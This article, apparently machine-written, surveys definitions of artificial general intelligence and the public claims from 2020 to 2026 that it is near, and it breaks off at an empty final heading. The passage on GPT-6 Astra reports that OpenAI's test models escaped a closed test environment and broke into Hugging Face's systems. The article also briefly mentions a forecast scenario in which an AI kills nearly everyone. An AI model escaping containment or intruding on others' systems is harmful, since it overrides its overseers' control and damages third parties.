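# Public claims that artificial general intelligence is near, and the stories of job loss and transcendence that go with them

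## What AGI means, and two older stories about thinking machines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all mental tasks. Most writers would accept this rough description but disagree about the exact meaning, and whether AGI is far off, close or already here depends in good part on which meaning a speaker has in mind. Since the early 2020s, company leaders, researchers and journalists have made many imminence claims, which are public statements that AGI will arrive within a few years or has just arrived. Two stories tend to accompany these claims. In the displacement narrative, machines will make most human labour unnecessary and leave people without work. In the transcendence narrative, they will carry humanity past present limits such as disease, scarcity and death.

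### Language models and benchmarks

The current claims mostly concern large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers start with billions of adjustable numbers, run the program over an enormous amount of writing, and adjust the numbers after each guess so that the right continuation becomes a little more likely. The trained model writes by predicting one piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. With tools such as a web browser or a code editor, it can also work through a task in many steps, and developers then call it an agent.

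The usual argument for linking text prediction to intelligence is that predicting well takes more than grammar. To continue a detective story, a tax form and a proof correctly, a program must also learn a good deal about the world, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026.

Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known right outcomes. A typical question, adapted from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), is what net force acts on a 2 kg object moving at a constant 3 metres per second. The answer is zero, because the velocity does not change. A system that just multiplies the two numbers gets 6 and loses the mark. A system's score is the share of items it gets right. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) credits benchmarks with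 much of the field's progress, since everyone faces the same test and can cheaply run it again. He adds that people who optimise for one number tend to take shortcuts with everything it leaves out.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on military technology. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind. The phrase did not catch on. In 2001 Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, came up with it again as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing, which appeared in 2007. Its contributors used AGI to mean a system with some self-understanding and self-control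 that could solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones that it did not know about when it was built. Learning was therefore part of the idea from early on, which matters for some of the arguments below.

Legg and Goertzel's circle was small and rather unfashionable. Artificial intelligence research began in the 1950s with the aim of matching the human mind, but after repeated disappointments most researchers had turned to narrower problems. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". He and his colleagues also expected machines to pass the human level, which Goertzel considered an arbitrary point, and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field.

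Companies then took up the idea. In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind, a London firm (now Google DeepMind) that set out to build general learning systems. OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and its stated aim was at first broader than AGI. As late as April 2018 Clark (2018), then its strategy and communications director, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence benefits all of humanity". The charter OpenAI published that month used "artificial general intelligence" instead. The Next Web, in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), interpreted this as a change of direction, from asking how AI could best serve people to building machines smarter than people. More recently, heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), reported that the company's new principles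 give AGI less weight than the charter did.

### Five definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". A system that needs a person to steer it therefore does not qualify, and neither does one that only matches its human colleagues. The charter does not specify which tasks count or how many make up "most", as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. It is unclear, for example, whether nursing or roofing counts. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) infer from OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 that the company did not have physical work in mind. They also point out that some abilities that belong to intelligence have no clear price, and that a machine produces no economic value until someone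 deploys it, which law or custom may prevent even when the machine could do the job. OpenAI itself does not always use the charter's definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and its contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, disregards the level of skill. He told Musser that generality and level are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that AGI had arrived because LLMs could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He considers language a special kind of task because anyone or anything that masters it can take on an open-ended range of others. In people,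 however, brain damage can take away speech and leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess intact. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs have no clean separation between language and reasoning. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential but find it insufficient, because a system that can attempt any sum but often gets it wrong is not competent.

Their own proposal keeps both dimensions but replaces the single threshold with five levels. A Level 1 ("Emerging") system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Level 2 ("Competent") means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3 ("Expert") the 90th, Level 4 ("Exceptional") the 99th, and Level 5 ("Superhuman") better than everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill, so for writing English, only literate, fluent adults count. A system's rating can be narrow, covering one kind of task,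 or general, covering most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Under this scheme, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman and narrow, and ChatGPT in 2023 was "Emerging AGI". The charter's AGI would be near Level 4, while most older definitions are closest to Level 2.

Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks a system must pass, or what share of them, so there is still no test for placing a system on the ladder. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also object to a simple choice between "narrow" and "general", and treat generality as a matter of degree.

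Hendrycks and colleagues do supply an instrument. For them AGI can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they spell this out with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from about a century of test results. The map gives them ten abilities, worth ten points each:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
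- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storage of new long-term memories
- retrieval of old ones
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Many of the sample items are easy for people, such as whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, or whether 5.11 is larger than 5.9. A total score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but both models got zero for storing new memories.

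The total depends on the equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues admit are one choice among many. They also warn against reading the total alone, because a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, move further away from relying on a single total. They list ten faculties of their own and propose comparing a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then reporting the results as a profile. Good tests for several of these faculties, including learning, do not yet exist.

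Chollet objects to adding up skills. He argues that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can get a system to any level of skill at a task, so its skill reveals little about how it would handle a task nobody prepared it for. People are easily misled because they are used to judging one another. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, and will probably learn other things well too. That inference fails for a chess program, which acquired its skill differently. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. A system is more intelligent if it can learn harder new tasks with less prior knowledge and experience. Joscha Bach, another early member of the AGI circle, applies a similar standard in criticizing today's models. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should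 not need to take in the entire internet, and that it would have read far less than people have and learn better. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's paper, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as a system that could learn every skill people can, at least as efficiently as they do.

A standard based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass it trivially. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a standard based on learning efficiency may instead be too narrow. If it is tied too closely to one class of puzzle, it may measure only skill at that kind of puzzle.

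### One calculator, two language models

Three machines show how much the definitions differ. The first is a pocket calculator. The second is GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2020, which wrote fluent but unreliable text. The third is a 2026 agent that finishes software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day, but does not keep learning on the job. Although it can take notes and consult them, its developers fixed its internal numbers before release, so a month of work does not make it more skilled.

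| Definition of AGI | Pocket calculator | GPT-3 (2020) | Agent of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No | No | Not shown |
| Generality at any level | No | Yes | Yes |
| Graded levels | No (Level 0) | "Emerging" at most | "Emerging" at least; "Competent" is disputable |
| Ten human abilities | No | No | No |
| Learning efficiency | No | No | In part |

The calculator meets none of these definitions, although it beats every human at arithmetic. It might score about one point for speed at sums on the battery of ten abilities.

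The definitions give more sharply different results for GPT-3. Agüera y Arcas says, "We got AGI when we started to have language", and by that standard GPT-3 was already AGI years ago. On Morris and colleagues' ladder, GPT-3 would be no higher than its successor ChatGPT, which is on a rung they do not regard as what people have usually meant by AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues did not score GPT-3, but it is almost three years older than GPT-4 and is very unlikely to have beaten GPT-4's 27%. For Chollet, GPT-3 would be a clear case of skill gained by training on large amounts of text.

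Whether the 2026 agent counts as AGI depends on how much weight each definition gives to the ability it lacks. The charter does not require learning on the job, so the question there is whether the agent outperforms people outside software. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes its September 2026 model as state of the art in computer use, science and professional work, among other things. That claim ranks the model against other models and does not establish that it outperforms the people who do most paid work. On the battery, an agent that cannot store new memories loses the points for that ability and cannot reach 100%. On the ladder the answer is unclear, because Morris and colleagues call learning new skills essential to generality but leave open whether any particular task is required.

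The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests how efficiently a player learns small turn-based games without being told the rules or the aim. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. It scored 62.7% when it had to carry its own notes forward and 99.9% when the set-up preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. By mid-November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97% in ARC Prize's *Results*. Within a game, then, such a system learns at least as efficiently as people do. But the games are small and closed, and the comparison leaves out the vast amount of text the model was trained on beforehand, which is what Bach complains of. ARC Prize does not call the result AGI.

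A claim that AGI is near is almost impossible to check if it doesn't define AGI. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave no definition or test when he spoke in September 2026 of the beginning of "the AGI era". A researcher named Johnson, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, described AGI as "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem".

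### The case for dropping the goal

Better definitions are one remedy, but *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field should give up AGI as its goal. It describes six "traps" that talk of AGI leads researchers into. First, the shared word creates an illusion of consensus. Second, it makes bad science worse, because no experiment can refute a claim of progress towards something undefined, and almost any result can be counted as support afterwards. Third, researchers treat the question of which abilities count as intelligence as technical, when it is partly a choice of values. Fourth, money, prestige or luck may determine the goal, as with the charter's stress on economic value or the pursuit of top benchmark scores. Fifth, a developer who calls a system general can put off saying what it is for, and until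 that is clear, nobody can test it under its normal working conditions. The paper calls this "generality debt". Sixth, a few companies with enormous computing resources set the direction of research, while other disciplines and the people the machines will affect have little say.

They want many specific goals instead of a single one, and more people involved in choosing them. They concede that careful work, such as the levels of AGI proposed by Morris and colleagues, may already avoid some of the traps. But they argue that AGI's appeal comes from being one grand unifying vision, which is hard to reconcile with having many goals. They add that no definition, however careful, will stop the public from hearing promises in the words "intelligence" and "general."

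The table supports their complaint about consensus. Their charge of bad science is harder to assess, since leaked test data and unreplicable results are problems in machine learning even when nobody mentions AGI, and they claim only that the term makes such faults worse. ARC Prize also provides a partial counterexample. It had said it expected efficiency in the number of actions to keep separating people from machines, then reported that Astra had proved it wrong. A definition of AGI has some scientific use if results can surprise its own supporters. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who wrote before that result, remained somewhat sceptical of the ARC benchmarks and saw them as one more leaderboard for companies to compete on. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, are more dismissive of the whole effort, arguing that the definitions vary mainly to suit the finances of those who offer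 them, or the mystique of a fringe ideology.

### Hopes and fears older than the term

People projected utopias and catastrophes onto thinking machines long before anyone spoke of AGI. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a fear attached:

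- "Immortality", the hope for a much longer life, goes with "inhumanity", the fear of losing one's identity.
- "Ease", a life free of work, goes with "obsolescence", the fear of becoming redundant.
- "Gratification", the hope that machines will fulfil one's desires, goes with "alienation", in which people become redundant to each other.
- "Dominance", or power over others by means of AI, goes with "uprising", in which the AI turns against its makers.

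Whether the hope or the fear in each pair comes true depends on who has control. The same machine that does all the work can bring ease or obsolescence. It gives leisure to someone who owns it or has a claim on what it produces, but someone whose employer owns it may lose their job. Likewise, a person who replaces failing organs and memories one at a time, and can stop, is living longer. If they have no say in whether the process continues, it is less clear whether the same person is still alive at the end. The pairs are unstable because a more capable machine could fulfill more of the hope but may also be harder to control.

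The displacement narrative adds a date to the fear of obsolescence. The transcendence narrative draws its most far-reaching claims from the hope of immortality and its promise of plenty from the hope of ease. A survey of this kind is evidence of what people imagine, and an old fear can still turn out to be right. Cave and Dihal argue that such perceptions can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate the technology, even when they have little to do with how it actually works. OpenAI's charter combines the fear of obsolescence with the hope of ease in its mission to ensure that systems which outperform humans at most economically valuable work benefit all of humanity.

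## How the claim that AGI is near took shape, 2020 to 2026

Public claims that AGI is near come in three kinds, which differ in how easily anyone can check them. Some speakers predict AGI by a certain date or within a number of years. If they defined AGI, others can check the prediction once that time has passed. Other speakers say that AGI is already here, which anyone with a definition can test immediately. A third group says that an age of AGI is beginning, or that the last stretch towards it has begun. These claims give neither a date nor a threshold, so it is hard to think of an observation that would prove them wrong.

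| Date | Speaker | What prompted the claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Elon Musk, Tesla | No single model | By a date: within five years |
| May 2022 | Nando de Freitas, DeepMind | Gato | Last stretch begun |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | GPT-4 and similar models | By a date: 5 to 20 years |
| October 2023 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig | The LLMs of 2023 | Already here |
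| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | Progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 | By a date: 2027 |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Reasoning models | Last stretch begun |
| April 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI's progress at coding | By a date: 2027 |
| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | The agents of 2025 | By a date: about ten years |
| December 2025 | Altman | No single model | Already here |
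| March 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | OpenClaw agents | Already here |
| July 2026 | Altman | GPT-5.6 | Very close, no date |
| 3 September 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Age begun; already here, as a personal view |
| 6 September 2026 | Huang | GPT-6 Astra | Already here |

### Scale as a route to AGI, 2020 to 2022

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained LLMs of very different sizes and measured each one's loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss fell smoothly as they added text, computing power or parameters, which are the model's adjustable numbers. When text and computing power were plentiful, it followed

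L(N) ≈ (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Ten times as many parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, so that it falls by 16%. The next tenfold increase brings another 16%. That is a modest return on a great deal of money, but a company could estimate it before spending the money.

OpenAI scaled up further that May with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. Given a few worked sums, it got two-digit additions right every time and three-digit additions right about 80% of the time. Models a tenth of its size did far worse.

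Some readers went further and concluded that simple networks, if made large enough and trained on enough data, would keep gaining abilities until they were generally intelligent. The essayist Gwern Branwen defended this view that year as the "scaling hypothesis". Kaplan's curve supports only part of it. The curve predicts how well a bigger model will guess text, but not which abilities come with a given loss, or whether any loss is low enough for a model to do a scientist's job.

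In July 2020, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the "GPT-3 hype is way too much" and called the model a very early glimpse of what AI would do. But that same month Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board, told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years.

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. When a writer at The Next Web argued that Gato made him doubt that people would ever achieve AGI, Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, answered on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He wrote that the remaining work was to make such models bigger, faster and safer, with better memory and more kinds of data. The evidence for his claim was rather thin. Gato had learned by imitating recorded examples,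 and it exceeded half of an expert's score on about 450 of its 604 tasks, which is a low bar. When someone asked how far Gato was from passing a Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a human in conversation, de Freitas himself replied, "Far still."

A month later the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Sentience, the capacity to feel, does not require intelligence or follow from it, though people often list Lemoine's claim among early AGI claims. His evidence was what LaMDA wrote about its own feelings, and a model trained on human writing will produce such passages whether or not it feels anything. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him in July. Agüera y Arcas, one of the managers who had reviewed and rejected it, had written in the Economist in June that he increasingly felt he was talking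 to something intelligent when he talked to LaMDA.

### ChatGPT and the spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Researchers had already seen most of its abilities, but they were new to the public. Millions of people could now compare what companies said about AGI with their own experience of using the chatbot.

Altman published the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February 2023. He treated AGI as something to prepare for but gave no date, writing that it "could happen soon or far in the future". He also called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", an idea he returned to in 2026. If ability rises smoothly, there may be no particular day on which AGI arrives, so a company can keep describing itself as approaching AGI indefinitely.

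GPT-4 came out on 14 March. OpenAI reported that it scored in around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, and researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, soon wrote of "sparks" of AGI in it. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Musk and the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wrote that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". They gave no date for AGI, but they raised the fears of both displacement and uprising. They asked, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" and whether to develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

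More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Fortune reported in 2025 that Musk had founded his own AGI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who had warned in 2021 about the harms of large models, argued that the letter itself spread hype. They said it presented speculative powerful minds as the danger and passed over the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power that were already happening.

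The next claim came from Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems and who had no model to sell. The New York Times reported on 1 May that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so. Two days later he put his new estimate at 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". He was impressed by GPT-4 and by how digital models can share knowledge. Thousands of copies of a model can learn separately and then share what they have learned by exchanging parameters, whereas people can only pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing. This is a reason to think that machines could overtake people, but it gives little indication of when.

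On 30 May Hinton signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman also signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by former OpenAI staff. The statement doesn't mention AGI or give a date, but when the heads of three companies racing to build a technology warn that it might end humanity, many listeners will assume that they expect to build it.

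Other prominent researchers thought LLMs were the wrong route to AGI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had called them an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI that February. He argued that predicting text would not give a machine a working model of the physical world or the ability to plan.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went to the opposite extreme in an October 2023 essay for Noema magazine. In addition to the case for generality described in the previous section, they compared the leading LLMs of 2023 to ENIAC. Completed in 1945, ENIAC was slow and hard to program, yet people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer, and later machines only improved on something that was general from the start. They predicted that people would look back on those LLMs in the same way. They blamed resistance to this view on suspicion of the tests, attachment to other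 theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences. The comparison is fair as far as generality goes, but it does not address the objection from Morris and colleagues that a general system must also be competent.

### Dates for AGI, 2024 to mid-2025

The most influential prediction of 2024 to give a date for AGI came from Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued that GPT-2 wrote roughly like a preschooler in 2019, and GPT-4 like a bright secondary-school pupil in 2023. He attributed the improvement partly to growth in the computing power used for training, which had risen about threefold a year, and partly to better methods, which had made each unit of computing power about three times as productive each year.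 Together these gave roughly a tenfold gain each year. Developers also kept removing handicaps, for example by giving models tools or time to reason. If all this continued for four more years, he expected another jump of the same size, to a system that could do the work of an AI researcher. Many copies of that system could then speed up AI research and set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability caused by AI improving AI.

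The comparison with schooling is the weak part of the argument. Computing power can be measured, but "preschooler" and "secondary-school pupil" are Aschenbrenner's impressions of a model's writing, and nothing guarantees that the next tenfold gains will take a system through the stages of a human education.

Altman, meanwhile, had begun to lower expectations of AGI's impact. In December 2024 he guessed that AGI would arrive earlier than most people expected, and added that "it will matter much less". Heath, in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, contrasted this with OpenAI's claim nearly two years earlier that AGI would "elevate humanity".

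A month later Altman sounded bolder. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with o1 in September 2024 and a preview of o3 in December. In a January 2025 post called *Reflections*, he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. He claimed to know how to build AGI but gave no date for it, and engineers have sometimes taken decades to build things they already knew how to build. Within two weeks, excitement on Twitter had grown so much that Altman asked his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold. "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," he wrote.

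Amodei, who dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", said in February 2025 that systems comparable to a country of geniuses might come in 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly come by 2030. In April the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that Kokotajlo had set up after leaving OpenAI, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story built on similar dates. In it, an invented company called OpenBrain automates programming in early 2027, uses this to speed up its research, and has superintelligence by about the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the AI kills nearly everyone and another in which people keep control. The title made 2027 the easiest date to remember, but Kokotajlo and his four co-authors offered the story as a scenario. They considered 2027 one of the most likely years, and their median estimates were somewhat later.

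### The cooler months after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. At the briefing, Altman called it generally intelligent but said it did not keep learning from what it encountered in use, an ability he felt was part of AGI. Many users found it a smaller step than GPT-4 had been. When CNBC asked Altman about GPT-5 and AGI the same week, he replied that AGI was "not a super useful term". He argued that rapid progress had made the idea harder to define, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is ‘not a super…’* (2025).

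That was a big change of tone. That month, Fortune recalled that OpenAI's head of sales had named her team "AGI Sherpas" and that the company's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!"

The two most discussed sceptics of the autumn were insiders. Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October that AGI was about a decade away. He argued that the agents of the day did not work well enough to employ because they were not clever enough, could not reliably use a computer and did not remember what people told them. He expected fixing these problems to take about ten years. He said afterwards that his estimate was several times more pessimistic than those heard at a typical San Francisco party, but still optimistic compared with those of outright sceptics.

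Sutskever told Patel in November that the age of scaling was over. He said that from 2020 to 2025 companies had a recipe and only needed to scale it up, but now they needed new ideas again. His evidence was the gap between models' test results and their performance in use. A model does very well on a hard benchmark, but when a user asks it to fix a bug, it introduces a second one, and when the user complains, it brings back the first. He concluded that models generalise far worse than people. He also questioned AGI as a target, because by the usual definitions a human being is not an AGI. People lack most knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, the same range that Hinton had given in 2023 as a warning. Kokotajlo moved his own estimate to around 2030. These estimates still put AGI within most readers' lifetimes,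 but the expectation that it would arrive within two or three years had weakened.

### Altman's "whooshing by" and the confidence of early 2026

In December 2025, the mood at OpenAI's headquarters was "Code Red" because of Google's Gemini 3, according to *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025). In an interview published on 18 December on Kantrowitz's Big Technology Podcast, Altman suggested that everyone agree that "AGI kinda went whooshing by". He said it had not changed the world much, though it would in the long term, but "okay, fine, we built AGIs". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes these remarks at length and notes that Altman had predicted as early as 2024 that AGI would pass with little effect on society.

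Taken literally, this places AGI in the past. Altman's reason was that "we never defined that", which is odd because his company's charter has contained a definition since 2018. By that definition, AGI would have outperformed people at most economically valuable work, and it is hard to see how that could have happened unnoticed. To avoid the same confusion over superintelligence, he proposed defining it as a system that would do a better job than any person, even one helped by AI, as president of the United States, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory. This standard is much more demanding, but no country is going to test it by making an AI system president.

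By this point the heads of the laboratories no longer agreed even roughly on when AGI would arrive. The Atlantic's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* reports that less than two years earlier their forecasts had been fairly similar, all pointing to the late 2020s. Now Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive by the end of 2026, Hassabis thought AGI might take another decade, and Altman treated it as already achieved. Some of the spread reflects different expectations of the technology, but they must also have been forecasting different things, because Altman and Hassabis were looking at much the same models.

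Confidence returned over the following months, mostly through announcements that AGI had arrived. In February 2026 a comment in Nature argued that existing LLMs already had human-level intelligence. In March, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "We've achieved AGI". Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that the remark revived the argument about what the term means. Huang's test was whether an AI could create a company worth $1 billion. He pointed to OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents, and imagined agents that designed online influencers or ran digital communities, but he could not name a billion-dollar company that an agent had built. He did not think an AI could run Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling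 GPUs*.

Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz that spring that the question of how far text models could go had been answered, and that "it is going to go to AGI". This contradicted LeCun directly and Sutskever in part. Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* linked his confidence to OpenAI's decision to drop video generation and concentrate on its core models and on software that operates a computer for the user.

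OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once tied some of the two companies' obligations to the arrival of AGI. According to the blog Tech Trenches, an April 2026 amendment meant that OpenAI could no longer end its revenue-sharing payments on the grounds that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's leaders could then use the term more freely, because those payments no longer depended on it.

In July Altman told the podcast Invest Like the Best that AGI was "very close" and that GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's leading model, was near the threshold. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, 龙's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, also reported that he admitted he was perhaps too confident about the models to come. Seven months earlier, he had said that AGI had already gone by. He did not explain the difference, and may have changed his mind or used the word in two senses.

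### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, for more safety testing after learning that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance.

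Altman made conflicting statements about AGI in the days before the launch. On 2 September he told Axios (2026) that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that people were "sailing in unknown waters". At a preview for selected customers, he said he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things in a way that matters, "a very AGI-like thing". On the Sources podcast, however, he called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". Asked what it would mean to declare that AGI had arrived, he said there was no significance in it, and that people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". He nevertheless said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", Information Age reported.

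Brockman spoke to reporters at the launch on Thursday 3 September. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its site in Texas. It was the company's largest training run so far, and the first in which earlier models played a significant part in supervising the training. In a demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while looking for food and booking a tennis court. It had also helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, and had scored close to perfect on several benchmarks. Brockman stressed its use of a computer, where it could get through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed".

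Brockman drew conclusions of varying strength from this. He granted that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about the time of the briefing, and said "it might be about this model". He left the judgement to the reader, but gave his own as "I think we're there." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the ..."

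So Brockman made two of the three kinds of claim in one briefing, along with a forecast about what people would say in a few years. The forecast is the most useful because someone can check it around 2028. Reporters mostly had to choose which parts of his remarks to include. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) gave both his personal belief and his hedges, while the headline *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) kept only the belief. OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results and did not use the term "AGI" (The Next Web, 2026), so the claim falls somewhere between a company statement and a private opinion.

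The blog Tech Trenches counts three tests that OpenAI has used for AGI: economically valuable work in the charter, a reported profit threshold in the Microsoft contract, and now Brockman's personal judgement. It describes this as a walk "from a claim you could test to a mood you cannot". The charter's test was a little harder to check than that implies, because the charter never specified the tasks, but OpenAI's tests have become less checkable. Astra's speed at filling in forms is good evidence that it is useful in an office, but Brockman offered no comparison of Astra with people across most paid work.

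On Sunday 6 September, Huang dropped his earlier hedges in a post on X that congratulated OpenAI, listed the number of Nvidia chips used for Astra, and said: "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." He ended the post, reprinted in Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026), by saying that 400,000 more chips were about to come online. He had deleted an earlier version that put the number of chips used at 300,000 instead of about 100,000, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). He did not mention his billion-dollar company. Eleven days earlier, on a call with investors, he had dismissed the AGI milestone as senseless because, he said, AI had already reached it for some tasks and was doing profitable work, according to TechSpot.

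### The replies

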